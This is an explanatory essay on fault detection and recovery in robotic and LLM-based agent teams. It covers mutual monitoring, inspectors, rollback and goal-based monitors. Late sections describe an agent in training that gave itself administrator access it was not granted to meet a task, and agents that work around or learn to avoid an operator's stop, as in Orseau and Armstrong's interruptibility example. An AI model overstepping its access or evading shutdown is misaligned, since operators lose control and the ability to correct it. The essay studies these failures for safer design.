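The method is sound because no member raises false alarms. The argument for completeness concerns two members following different plans that have a key agent. If the key agent is following one of these plans, any member following the other sees behaviour that does not fit. If the key agent is following a third plan, its behaviour cannot fit both original plans, so at least one of the two members sees a mismatch.

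Neither the scout nor the attackers can detect every failure alone, but together they miss none. Suppose both attackers miss the waypoint and fly on, while the scout detects it and goes ahead. To the attackers, the scout looks like a teammate on the route, so they raise no alarm. The scout does raise one, because it expects them to land and sees them flying. Now suppose headquarters orders a halt and only the scout misses the order. The scout sees two attackers on the ground, which is what it expects while they wait for it, so it raises no alarm. The attackers raise one, because the scout should have landed as well.

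Kaminka and Tambe worked through all eight combinations of pilots that could miss the waypoint. Six of the combinations put the team in disagreement.

| Who monitors, and what it assumes when in doubt | Disagreements detected, of 6 | False alarms in the other 2 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, agreement | 4 | 0 |
| One attacker, disagreement | 6 | 2 |
| One attacker, comparing both assumptions | 4 for certain, 2 needing a check | 2 needing a check |
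| Every member, agreement | 6 | 0 |

In these eight cases, the scout would have detected all six disagreements on its own. The experiment shows the value of a good vantage point, but the argument for having everyone watch depends on the proof and on situations such as the missed halt order. In a second set of cases, where radio messages did not reach their recipients, any one pilot monitoring with the most coherent explanation was enough.

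Detection was more reliable than diagnosis. When the scout's message to the attackers was lost, the scout correctly detected a disagreement but wrongly concluded that the attackers were halting on orders, when they were still waiting. Diagnosis failed every time the monitor had guessed the wrong plan.

After a correct diagnosis, the team must still decide what to do. An attacker that finds it has missed the waypoint could adopt its teammate's plan. But Kaminka and Tambe warn in *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK*, a shorter version of the work, that if each agent adopts the other's plan, they can end up in a loop or in deadlock.

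The guarantee is also limited to disagreements between agents. If all three pilots miss the waypoint, they fly on together, and the method correctly reports that the team agrees. In Kaminka and Tambe's preliminary figures, more than 30 per cent of reported failures involved a breakdown in the relationships between agents, so other methods have to catch a large share of failures. The proof also assumes that each observer's comparison works. It shows that a team can do without a perfect observer, but it doesn't cover a pilot whose monitoring software is faulty, which is the case Kennedy and Sloman were concerned with.

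Agents that observe their surroundings well need less information from each other, as the football players show. Kaminka and Tambe measured how long players took to agree again after one of them switched to a new team plan, with and without communication. In the 1997 team, the goalkeeper's group took an average of 5.8 time steps with communication and 32.8 without it. In the 1998 team, whose players were better at monitoring the field, the averages were 3.7 and 13.3. Losing communication made the 1997 team's results against a fixed opponent significantly worse, but had no statistically significant effect on the 1998 team's results.

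### Challengers and an inspector

Agents built on language models pass each other text when they work in teams, so they can check each other's work by reading it. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of doing this. In the "Challenger" method, every agent is also instructed that it may challenge what the others send. The "Inspector" is an additional agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. Choosing between them resembles choosing between built-in detection and a separate layer.

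Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty at a time, either by rewriting its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages, by default in a fifth of the lines. The main comparison used a team of analyst, coder and tester agents on 164 programming problems. The table gives the percentage solved.

| Condition | No checking | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
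|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Faulty coder | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Errors inserted in the coder's messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

Each method alone recovered most of the lost performance. The Inspector did better against the faulty coder and the Challenger against inserted errors, but only by six or seven problems in each case. Huang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about which method suits which fault. Using both gave the best result in every row, recovering 96 per cent of the loss with the faulty coder.

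These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which later models have overtaken, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest. The study also never made the Inspector faulty, so even with newer models it wouldn't test the main argument for mutual checking, which is that a system with it can survive the failure of a monitor. In two other teams, a fault in an agent that gave instructions did more damage than a fault in the agent that carried them out. One of these teams solved 22.0 per cent of the problems with a faulty product manager and 26.8 per cent with a faulty coder. An inspector that can rewrite every message has at least as much influence as a manager, so a faulty one might also do more damage than a faulty coder.

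Agents also trusted each other's claims too easily. Huang and colleagues found a program with a bug that other agents detected when the code had no comments. After the faulty agent added a comment saying it had corrected the bug, the others accepted the same code. This happened in all six systems they studied. Longer discussion did not solve the problem either. In a two-agent team with inserted errors, conversations that ended in correct code averaged 8.9 rounds, and those that ended in wrong code averaged 11.6.

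Evidence from outside the conversation was more useful. Inserted syntax errors had little effect on the team of analyst, coder and tester, because it ran its code through a compiler, which ignores comments. In most systems, semantic errors, such as starting a loop at 1 instead of 0, did more harm than syntax errors. Huang and colleagues think this is probably because semantic errors resemble correct code, so finding them takes a deeper understanding of the task. The compiler's usefulness is consistent with the results for agents that check their own plans. Most multi-agent systems run every role on the same language model, so a second agent may add no new knowledge even if its instructions differ.

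The study also compared how teams were organised. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent when agents passed work down a line, by 10.5 per cent when all of them exchanged messages as equals, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage of hierarchy to a senior agent that can compare several versions of the same answer. The study included only two systems of each type, so the difference could also come from other features of those systems. If their explanation is right, the advantage comes from having independent answers to compare, which a team of equals could also have.

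### Taking over from a silent teammate

*DRAMA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) deals with agents that disappear altogether. Each agent is both an executor, which does its own task, and a guardian, which listens for regular heartbeat messages from another agent. For every task, a central scheduler ranks the agents by spare capacity and how close they are. The top agent does the task, the second guards the first, the third guards the second, and so on. If the first agent stops sending heartbeats, the second takes over the task.

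The last agent in a task's chain has no guard within that chain, although the chain for another task may cover it. The central scheduler is outside the chains. DRAMA is therefore a mixed design in which peers handle dropouts and a separate layer assigns the work.

Zhao and colleagues tested DRAMA with up to five agents doing household tasks in a simulator. When agents dropped out, DRAMA finished its tasks and all five alternative systems failed, but none of the alternatives had a way to hand over an absent agent's task. Removing the peer-guarding chains from DRAMA gives a fairer test of their effect. In teams of four that lost one agent, removing the chains raised the average number of steps from 57.2 to 60.9, about 6 per cent. Agents also got in each other's way more often, performing the same action on the same object in 4.4 per cent of steps instead of 2.6.

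As in the DIARC robot experiment, the heartbeats would not reveal an agent that stays online and puts the plates in the wrong cupboard.

### From a team to the inside of one agent

Kaminka and Tambe's result does not transfer directly to a single agent, because it matters mainly when the evidence is ambiguous. A helicopter pilot has to guess what its teammates are doing, but the components of one rover can report the number of the plan they are following, and a single program can compare the numbers. If the reports are accurate, this central check is sound and complete. Kaminka and Tambe analyzed the football games this way, using one program that read the recorded plans of all the players.

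Their method becomes useful again when a report may be false. Suppose the planner cancels the fifth sample and sends the rover home, and the arm controller acknowledges the new plan but keeps warming up the drill. The plan numbers match, but the power manager can measure a current on the arm's supply that driving home would not draw. The condition about key agents then works as a design rule: for any two plans that components might confuse, the designer should make sure that at least one component does something measurably different under each plan, and that another component measures it.

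Some faults are the opposite: two components do the same thing when only one should, as when a power manager and a monitoring layer both respond to a short circuit. Kaminka and Tambe show that a single monitor can still be either sound or complete for such conflicts, with the two assumptions swapped. They leave open whether the stronger result for many observers holds for them too.

Independence is the property of teams that transfers least well to a single agent. Three helicopters have three sets of sensors, so it takes three separate faults, or one shared cause, for all of them to miss a waypoint. The rover's components work from a single state estimate and usually share a computer and a power supply. If the planner has given them all the same incorrect dusk time of 19:00, comparing them will not reveal the error. Takeover is also harder within one agent, since the rover's navigator cannot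 drill, whereas a teammate can finish another's household task. Monitors are an exception because they are mostly software, so a second computer can run a spare.

Kennedy and Sloman's mutual repair suits a single agent better than a team because the monitors must be able to read and change each other's internal processes. One developer can arrange that within one machine, but allowing it between agents that belong to different companies would be a serious security risk.

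On the rover, a modest version would pair the monitoring layer with the power manager. The power manager could occasionally send the layer a test request for a drive that the battery plainly cannot support, and the executive would never carry out that drive. If the layer approved the request, the power manager would cut power to the wheels. This would catch decision logic that keeps running but approves everything, which a heartbeat cannot detect. In return, the layer would compare the power manager's charge figure with its own voltage reading, which would catch the aged cell. The pair would catch the wrong time for dusk only if one of them got the time of dusk from a source other than the planner.

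## Containing a fault and recovering from it

Suppose the rover's power manager has just found the aged battery cell. The planner has already used the false charge figure of 300 watt-hours, and the executive is about to start a drive based on it. The agent has to prevent further harm from that figure and then decide how to carry on with less charge. How far the harm can spread depends largely on the containment boundaries that the designer set in advance. The effects of a fault inside a containment boundary should not cross it.

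### Partitions and the FAILSAFE prototype

Butler's fault containment regions need separate hardware and power supplies. Programs that share one computer need a software boundary, which aircraft builders can get from an operating system that follows the ARINC 653 standard. The operating system divides the computer into partitions, each with its own memory and share of processor time. A program that crashes or runs in an endless loop can't overwrite another partition's data or use up its time. Partitions communicate only through channels that engineers set up beforehand.

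FAILSAFE, a NASA-sponsored project, put a monitor behind such a boundary. Its prototype, described in Tech Briefs (2010), simulated the software that controls a Space Shuttle during an aborted launch. The sequencing ran in one partition, the input and output in another, and the health monitor in a third, where it read the traffic between the other two through "sampling ports". The monitor would therefore keep running if the abort software crashed, and a bug in the monitor could not corrupt the abort software's memory. The developers built the monitor with MDS, a framework meant for built-in detection, but used it here as a separate layer.

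The boundaries also determine how much of the system must restart. Barry and Horvath, in *Goal-Based Flight Software Health Management Services*, explain that ARINC 653 sorts errors into three levels: a single process, a partition, or the whole computer module. For a process error, the application's programmer writes a handler that can restart the process, restart its partition or shut the partition down. For the other two levels, the engineers who assemble the system list the responses in tables. On the rover, if the routine that folds the arm crashed, the handler would restart that routine, and after a second crash it might restart the arm's partition, while the navigator kept driving.

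FAILSAFE's monitor could guard the safety controls and also had authority over the abort software, so that it could work around problems and still get the best possible abort. That authority makes a wrong decision by the monitor more dangerous, because a partition protects the abort software's memory from the monitor but doesn't stop the monitor from ordering the software to shut down. Barry and Horvath still listed containment barriers and rollbacks as features to develop, so the prototype shows how to arrange such a monitor but not how well it contains faults.

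Neither a partition nor a separate power supply stops false information that arrives through a permitted channel. Once an independent voltage reading shows that the power manager's figure of 300 is wrong, the agent must find every plan that already depends on it. If each plan lists the values it used, the executive can halt the affected plans immediately.

### The recovery choices

JPL's practice is to design several levels of response where possible and carry them out in order of increasing severity. A designer should skip the milder responses, though, if trying them would leave too little time for a stronger one. For example, a response whose failure takes 40 seconds to detect is a poor first choice when the time to criticality is 60 seconds, because it leaves only 20 seconds for the next response.

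The mildest response is to retry. If the drill doesn't start, the executive sends the command again. This often works for software as well as for motors. In *Tolerance of Design Faults*, Powell, Arlat and colleagues (2011) note that the bugs left in a program after testing are usually subtle and triggered only by rare conditions, so a second attempt under slightly different conditions may succeed. Retrying causes an error when the first attempt worked and only the confirmation was lost. If the command was "advance the drill by 5 centimetres", repeating it advances the drill 10 centimetres in total. Engineers call a command idempotent if it is safe to repeat, as "move the drill to a depth of 5 centimetres" is.

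Restarting a component clears corrupted memory and breaks a deadlock like the one in Remote Agent, but the component loses any data it had not stored elsewhere, and the defect that stopped it remains. A navigator that crashes on the image of a particular rock will restart, take another picture of the rock and crash again. JPL therefore makes most of its fault responses self-limiting, according to Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft*. The software disables each of these responses after its last action.

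Switching to a spare is the right response when the unit itself has broken and the spare does not share the fault, as it did on Ariane 501. Avoiding shared faults may require very different designs, as in the Airbus A320. Powell and colleagues describe flight control computers that each run two differently written programs on the same inputs and disconnect their own output if the results diverge. One computer at a time moves the control surface and regularly sends "I'm alive" messages. If it drops out, the next in a fixed order takes over. Four such computers can control the aircraft's pitch. They are of two types, with different processors and manufacturers, and run four different programs in all.

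The switch to the spare can also fail. JPL reports many cases in which a supposedly redundant system did not switch to its backup when the main unit stopped. It recommends tracing every circuit that connects the two units, to prove that no failure in one can damage the other or block the switch.

Returning to a saved state helps if the agent's data has become corrupt and a good copy exists. It fails if the agent made the copy after the error occurred. It can also leave the agent with outdated data. A rover that restores its morning state at 15:00 will have a record of an empty sample rack and a full battery.

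If the world has changed but the planner's model is still good, the agent can replan. Powell and colleagues distinguish making a completely new plan from plan repair, in which the robot keeps carrying out the usable parts of the old plan while the planner fixes the rest. Repair saves time because other activities generally stop during full replanning. If the parts it kept conflict with a goal, the planner has to make a completely new plan anyway.

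A safe state is the last resort, used when the cause of a fault is unknown or milder responses have failed. In JPL's usual version, the spacecraft switches off everything non-essential, turns to an attitude that keeps its temperature within limits, and stops its current sequence of commands. If it cannot protect its hardware, receive commands and send data all at once, it prioritizes them in that order.

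### When stopping is not safe

That last resort is available only if the agent can stop safely. Atkins et al. contrast a mobile robot, which can slow down or stop while its software works out a response, with an automated aircraft, which must respond in time and keep flying. Engineers call a design fail-safe if it stops safely after a fault, and fail-operational if it keeps working. The A320's individual computers are fail-safe, since each stops sending output when its programs produce different results, but together they are fail-operational.

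Railway signalling can use both in turn. At Rome's Termini station, three computers vote on each decision, and a separate hardware device cuts off any computer that disagrees with the other two. The remaining two keep the station running only while they agree.

A machine can also change category during a mission. A spacecraft cruising between planets can wait two weeks for help, but one that stops its engine during orbit insertion will fly past the planet. JPL therefore ranks completing a critical event above the spacecraft's safety. The software does not restart an ordinary sequence that a fault response has cancelled, but a critical sequence waits for the response to finish and then continues. JPL also permits engineers to disable some monitors or responses during a critical event, because a false alarm could then make the mission fail.

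### A planner with a second model

Replanning with a wrong model produces another bad plan. To address this, researchers at LAAS-CNRS gave a robot two models of the same task, built in different ways. The robot's planner, IxTeT, consists of a model that lists objects, possible actions and constraints, and an engine that searches for a plan that satisfies the constraints. A small program called FTplan coordinates two copies of the planner, each with its own model.

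The robot cannot detect a faulty plan by comparing the two planners' results. Two good plans may visit the same rocks in a different order, so a difference proves nothing, and voting does not work either. Powell and colleagues propose four other ways to detect a fault:

- A watchdog timer raises an alarm if the search for a plan takes too long or gets stuck.
- A plan analyser checks a finished plan against a set of constraints before the robot starts it.
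- A plan failure detector reports when an action fails during execution.
- A goal checker tests whether the robot is actually achieving its goals as it carries out the plan.

FTplan requests a plan from one planner and starts the timer. If no plan arrives in time, or the analyser rejects the plan, it switches to the other planner. If a plan passes, the robot carries it out and FTplan updates the list of remaining goals. After a failed execution, FTplan gives priority to the planner that did not produce the failed plan. If both planners fail in a row from the same starting state, it reports a mission failure so that the robot can enter a safe state.

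FTplan can retry a failed planner later, because an obstacle may have caused a correct plan to fail, and a faulty model may still work in situations that don't involve its fault. Like the decision logic in Simplex, FTplan has no backup, so it has to be simple enough for engineers to show, or at least reasonably assume, that it has no faults.

The researchers tested the design on a simulated planetary rover that had to photograph rocks, send data to an orbiter during set periods, and return to its starting point. The mature model, which had already run on a real robot, described positions by coordinates, while the new second model used named places. They used a tool to make 28 small changes, or mutations, to the mature model, then compared a robot that had only this model with one that had both. For each fault, they ran four missions in each of four worlds with increasingly difficult obstacles,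 running each combination three times.

With the injected faults, the second model reduced failed missions by 41 per cent in the three easier worlds. A mission counted as failed if the robot missed even one goal. The reduction fell to 29 per cent when the hardest world was included, but even a planner without faults often found no solution in that world.

The prototype had no plan analyser, so it detected most bad plans only by carrying them out, and by then some goals could no longer be achieved. As a result, the robot with two models and injected faults still did worse than a robot with one fault-free model. Adding an analyser would probably help a lot, though Powell and colleagues call this a research topic in its own right. Soteria's verifier now does a similar job for airline bookings.

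The experiment also favoured the second model, because all the faults were put into the first. The results therefore show how much a fault-free alternative helps, but not how often two teams would make the same mistake. Both planners used the IxTeT engine, so a fault in the engine could make both fail.

The design added little computing overhead. *Fault tolerant planning*, a later article on it, reports no significant impact on performance. The main cost is building and maintaining another model. Powell and colleagues cite another fault-tolerant software system in which this kind of diversity increased the cost of development, from functional specification to system test, by 42 to 71 per cent. A planning model is only part of an agent's software, so the overall increase should be smaller.

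### Two correct responses that wreck the rover

FTplan makes all the decisions, so it can start one recovery at a time. In an agent with built-in detection, several components can respond at once. Suppose the rover is climbing a slope of loose gravel and the navigator detects that the wheels are slipping. The navigator correctly stops the rover and uses the motors to hold it still while looking for another route, which takes about 20 seconds.

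The power manager now measures a high current in motors that are not turning. On flat ground this means a jammed wheel, and the windings would overheat after 60 seconds, so the power manager cuts power to the motors after 10 seconds. The rover rolls backwards, accelerating at 0.5 m/s², and 4 seconds later hits a boulder 4 metres behind it at 2 m/s. Both components followed sound rules, and neither had a fault.

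JPL's rule for dividing responsibilities would have prevented this. Morgan says a subsystem gets its own fault response only if it can recover without affecting the normal operation of another subsystem. Cutting power to the wheels affects the navigator, so that response belongs at the system level. JPL's priorities would also help, because they put critical functions ahead of performance and consumables, and on a slope, holding the rover still is more critical than sparing the motors.

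Another remedy is to run one response at a time. JPL assumes in its designs that no second fault will occur before the response to the first has finished, and treats any further alarms during that time as symptoms of the first fault. Under this rule, the motor current would count as a symptom of the slipping wheels, and the power manager would wait. Waiting is correct here, but the rule would also delay the response to a real short circuit that happened in those 20 seconds. JPL sets recovery from several faults at once as a goal rather than a minimum requirement.

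Escalating after a set wait limits this risk. The power manager could raise its alarm after 10 seconds and leave the decision to the monitoring layer. If the layer takes 30 seconds to decide and 5 to lock a mechanical parking brake, the rover is secure after 45 seconds, with 15 seconds to spare. If the layer hasn't responded after 60 seconds, the power manager should cut the power anyway, because burnt-out motors would not hold the rover either.

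Cassini, the probe that orbited Saturn, used both a fixed order and escalation. Its undervoltage response followed JPL's usual pattern, with one addition for a short circuit in one of its three generators. The power subsystem would first disconnect the generators from each other. Once the main computer was running again, its fault protection would reconnect the healthy ones and put the spacecraft into safe mode. The two levels could not conflict, because the computer's fault protection started only after the power subsystem had finished.

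Cassini's response to a loss of contact escalated over days. A timer restarted whenever a command arrived from Earth. If it ran out, typically after several days of silence, the spacecraft entered safe mode and waited 15 hours. It then began to swap radio units and antennas, waiting five to seven hours between swaps so that operators could try each new configuration. Finally, it switched to its other main computer, and the cycle repeated until a command got through. This is the one response that JPL does not make self-limiting, since a spacecraft that stopped trying might be lost for good. The long waits are useful because the fault could also be in an antenna on the ground, and the spacecraft cannot detect that.

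### Undoing what a software agent has done

Recovery is harder for a software agent in that some of its actions cannot be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own context from changes to the outside world. According to the paper, a program can always cut the context back to an earlier point but can only partly reverse the outside changes.

A checkpoint, or saved state, of an agent's workspace has to include running programs as well as files. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that some coding agents restore their files with Git, a version-control tool, but leave running programs as they are. A server may then keep using settings that no longer exist on disk. Common methods of copying and restoring files take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. DeltaBox aims to restore files and running programs together in milliseconds, so that an agent can save its state often.

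No checkpoint can cancel a hotel room, so the agent needs a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapt a method that database researchers introduced in 1987 under the name "saga". Every step T in a workflow has a compensating step C. If the fourth step fails after three have succeeded, the system runs

C₃, C₂, C₁.

The agent undoes completed steps in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If it has booked a hotel and then a train but cannot get a flight, it cancels the train and then the hotel. SagaLLM also records the dependencies between steps to identify which ones a failure affects.

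Compensation can leave traces, such as a cancellation fee, and other people may act on a booking before it is cancelled. It also can't undo a sent email. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts actions before the agent takes them. The system carries out reversible actions immediately and compensates for them if the task fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails and money transfers, until the whole group of steps is ready to become final, and doesn't carry them out if a step fails before then.

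Mohammadi and colleagues tested this on retail tasks from τ-bench, using the older model GPT-4.1 and a 30 per cent chance of a fault in each call. Atomix completed 57 per cent of the tasks without duplicate or leftover effects, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for most alternatives. Returning to a checkpoint and replaying the steps did about as well, at 53 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful with only 30 tasks per method. Holding actions back did show an advantage in a separate test on emails, where Atomix stopped all 500 that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should.

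These results depend on each action being labelled correctly. If a developer wrongly marks a bank transfer as reversible, it goes out at once. Holding actions back also doesn't suit tasks in which the agent needs a reply to its email before it can continue.

The agent may not know whether an action took place. If a payment service charges a card but its confirmation gets lost, the agent receives only an error. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task once normally and once with a fault of this kind. Two small open models completed 83.5 per cent of the normal runs, and recovered from the fault in 46.7 per cent of the tasks they could complete normally. Simply retrying produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge, in 53.3 per cent of trials. Two newer commercial models recovered in only 21.5 per cent of cases when they simply retried.

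The right response depended on when the fault occurred. The table gives the commercial models' recovery rates, in per cent, on four tasks where a fault could occur at each of the three points.

| Recovery method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2 | 0 | 43.1 |
| Retry with an identifying key | 77.4 | 0 | 46.0 |
| Check what happened, then retry if needed | 76.9 | 25.9 | 75.0 |

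The key lets a service recognise a repeated request and ignore it, which makes the request idempotent. Keys made little difference in the table because many of the simulated services did not support them. When Sah and colleagues added support to every service in the full set of 12 tasks, recovery from a lost confirmation rose from 33.2 to 97.2 per cent, with no duplicates. This strongly supports building the protection into the tools, where it works whatever the model does.

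Neither keys nor simple retries helped with a change that had stopped partway. Checking first let the agent recover a cloud deployment, because it could see that the new service was running and only had to direct traffic to it. In a code repository, a leftover lock file blocked further work, and knowing about the problem did not help without a permitted way to fix it. The exact percentages may not hold elsewhere, because they come from only four tasks and the researchers added the checking method after their main study.

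An agent can also undo repairs that make things worse. *STRATUS* (Chen et al., 2025) uses a group of agents to repair cloud services. According to *POLAR* (2026), an undo agent records the actions taken and reverses them if a severity measure indicates that the repair should not be kept. Chen et al. report a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier repair agents, but this compares whole systems and does not isolate the benefit of undoing. *POLAR* criticizes this approach because people can review the rollback only after it has run. It proposes that the agent specify how to reverse an action before taking it.

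Few agents can roll back after a fault yet. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds that rollback is the rarest of the capabilities it examined, especially when the effects to be undone are outside the agent. To reverse decisions based on a bad record, an agent must have noted which decisions used it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends classifying actions by whether they can be compensated for, and requiring explicit permission for those that can't. It also warns that undoing one agent's work gets difficult when other agents have been changing the same data.

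A good undo system may make users supervise their agents less carefully. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises this as a moral hazard, since whoever runs the rollback service bears the consequences of the user's poor supervision. Rollback is more limited for robots because it cannot reverse a physical injury.

### Which arrangement contains which fault

Detection built into a component best contains faults that spread through power, heat or a stopped program. Partitions and separate power supplies protect the rest of the system if the component fails to act. A separate layer with its own measurements is better at containing faults that spread through false information.

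| What spreads | What limits it best | Where that belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A short circuit, a crash or a program stuck in a loop | A fast cut-off or restart inside a partition | The component and its operating system |
| A false reading | A comparison with an independent source, and a list of the plans that used it | A separate layer |
| A faulty plan | A check before execution, then a planner with a different model | A separate layer above the planners |
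| Local responses that conflict | Fixed priorities and an agreed wait | A top-level program |
| A repeated request | Keys that make repeats harmless | The tool that receives the request |
| An action that nobody can undo | Holding it until the other steps have succeeded | A separate layer between the agent and its tools |

A design error shared by several parts can get past any of these boundaries, because each part already contains it. Moving the monitor does not help. The A320's four pitch programs and LAAS's second model limit shared errors by making the parts different, but only where the parts differ.

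## Supervising an agent that pursues high-level goals

Every part of a planning agent works towards the goal its operators set, so a mistake in the goal affects all the parts. When operators send a goal instead of a list of commands, the planner chooses the steps. The operators do not get to leave out harmful steps, as they can when writing commands, and may not learn what the steps were until the agent has finished. Someone therefore has to protect anything the goal does not mention, and has to be able to stop the agent even though its recovery software is designed to keep it running.

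### What a goal lets a monitor check

A monitor can check an agent's results against its stated goal without relying on the agent's plan. *An agent model for fault-tolerant systems* (Zorzo and Meneguzzi, 2005) describes agents whose designers specify a goal and leave the method to a planner. The fault-tolerance mechanism then checks the results against that same goal. Zorzo and Meneguzzi also expect designers to make fewer specification errors because they don't have to write out the method.

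The case study is a simulated factory cell that presses metal plates. It has a feeding table, two presses, a two-armed robot, and a belt that carries the finished plates away. The agent's goals are to press every plate that arrives and put it on the belt. For a new plate, it plans to lift the plate from the table with the first arm, load it into the first press, and run that press. If the first press fails while the arm is holding the plate, the agent makes a new plan that uses the second press. A monitor that compared each step with a stored sequence would raise an alarm, but a monitor that checks the goal can accept the result without a new rule.

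The agent also drops goals it cannot achieve, because it may pursue a goal only if it has at least one plan that would achieve it. If the first arm fails while it is holding the plate, for example, no sequence of actions in the agent's model will get the plate to a press, so the agent abandons that goal. The cell existed only in a simulator, and Zorzo and Meneguzzi left real-time operation for later work.

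Johnson and colleagues tie fault detection even more closely to goals. One of their definitions of failure is the inability to achieve a system goal, so nobody can tell whether the system has failed without first specifying the goal. They add that only quantities related to the system's goals are worth checking for anomalies. This avoids a lot of unnecessary monitoring, but if the operators forget to include something they care about in the goals, no monitor will cover it.

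### A plan that meets the goal and does harm

Suppose the direct route home from the rover's fifth rock crosses a plot of bare soil that scientists must keep free of wheel tracks for a long experiment. Everyone on the team knows about the plot, but nobody thought to mention it in the goal. The rover is ready to leave at 16:10, and dusk falls at 18:00. The drive home takes 100 minutes across the plot or 130 minutes around it, and the battery has enough charge for either route.

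| Plan | Samples | Home by dusk? | Meets the goal? | The plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the fifth sample, drive across | 5 | Yes, 17:50 | Yes | Ruined |
| Take the fifth sample, drive round | 5 | No, 18:20 | No | Intact |
| Skip the fifth sample, drive round | 4 | Yes | No | Intact |

The planner chooses the first plan because no other plan meets the goal. The monitoring layer has its own clock and battery reading and the correct time for dusk, and it approves the plan. It would also reject both plans that spare the plot, so in this case it favours the plan that damages it. Better sensors would not change this, because the layer already measures correctly but judges plans by an incomplete standard.

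OpenAI's August 2026 report on a security incident at Hugging Face describes an agent in training that had to publish a post on a test website with a particular update time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself administrator access, which the task had not called for, and changed it. The agent received a reward because the result met the task's requirements. OpenAI notes that such rewards can reinforce the behaviour.

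The remedy is to state limits separately from the goal. For the rover, the scientists could map the forbidden areas and send the map directly to the monitoring layer, bypassing the planner. The planner also needs a copy, or it will keep proposing routes that the monitoring layer rejects. Once the limit is in force, no plan meets the whole goal, so the planner has to drop the fifth sample or ask the operators. Someone still has to write such limits, which MDS can represent as goals to avoid certain conditions.

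Nobody can list every limit, though. Madhulika Srikumar, who leads AI safety work at the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that constraints depend on people predicting failures, and that monitoring exists for the failures they can't predict. That is true of a monitor that looks for unusual behaviour, but the plot shows that even an alert monitor needs some standard that covers the harm.

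A designer can get partial protection against unlisted limits by listing what is allowed instead of what is forbidden. If the rover may drive only along corridors that the team has surveyed and approved, the layer will block the direct route even if nobody remembered the plot when writing the rules, but it will also block many harmless routes. The system could also show the planned route to an operator, who would probably notice the plot immediately. The operators take 40 minutes to respond, so they would have to receive the plan by 15:40.

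### When a stop looks like a fault

Fault recovery software is designed to restore progress when something interrupts it, so it may treat an operator's stop as another disturbance and work around it. This is an inference from how such software works, but it is plausible because two earlier designs could do this while working as intended. The registry in the DIARC robot restarts components whose heartbeats stop, so if an operator shut down the navigator by hand, it might start again. In DRAMA, a second agent takes over the task of one that stops communicating, so if an operator switched off a single household agent, another would take over its work.

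MDS is a useful test of the inference because it represents the operators' intentions explicitly. JPL says the software can replan after a fault or other disruption, such as a resource problem, a change in the environment or a newly discovered opportunity. Suppose the rover runs on MDS and has a goal to drive home. The operator could stop it in two ways.

If the operator opens a switch to cut power to a rover's wheels, the agent controlling the rover still has the goal of driving home. The drive fails because the wheels are not turning, and the agent responds as usual by delaying the drive and then looking for another way to achieve it. When the power comes back, the rover may set off again.

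If the operator instead sends a new goal, "keep the wheels still until further notice", the intention itself changes. The controller now works to keep the rover where it is and treats any movement as the disturbance, so the inference fails. But the new goal conflicts with the drive already in the schedule, and MDS accepts only goals that are consistent with one another. If the scheduler resolved the conflict by rejecting the new goal, it would reject the stop. The designer therefore has to give a stop priority over every other goal, so that the scheduler removes the drive instead.

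### Learning without learning to avoid the button

An agent that learns from rewards can learn to avoid being stopped even if it has no recovery software. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it gets no reward. The average reward for carrying boxes is therefore at most 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. The operator only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the interruptions changed its task.

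A second example shows how an agent can end up out of the operator's reach. One course of action pays 1 per step but passes through a situation in which the operator may interrupt. The other pays 0.9 per step, and nobody interrupts it. The agent values each step half as much as the one before, so without interruptions the first course is worth

1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2,

and the second is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, the value of the first course falls below 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account will choose the second course, and the operator will never get to use the button.

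Orseau and Armstrong's solution begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. When the operator presses the button, the agent switches from its normal policy to an interruption policy, such as stopping all movement. The probability of an action is then

θI × (its probability under the interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (its probability under the normal policy),

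where I is the probability that the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys such a call. An agent is safely interruptible if the interruptions have no lasting effect on what it learns. In the long run, its normal policy must be as good as if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again.

Whether an agent is safely interruptible depends on its learning method. Q-learning, the method used in the grid experiment on the metacognitive loop, estimates the value of an action by assuming that the agent will take the best available action next. A forced stop doesn't change which action would have been best, so Q-learning is already safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action that the agent actually takes next. If the operator forced that action, Sarsa lowers its value estimate for the step that led to it. Orseau and Armstrong say a simple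 modification corrects this.

The result has conditions that matter for a real machine. The agent has to keep exploring, which constant interruptions could prevent, so θ starts below 1 and rises towards it. One schedule that satisfies the proof is

θ = 1 − c/√n,

where n is the number of times the agent has been in a given state and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore one call in ten on its hundredth visit. That is acceptable in a simulator but not beside a cliff. The proof for Q-learning also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out irreversible accidents.

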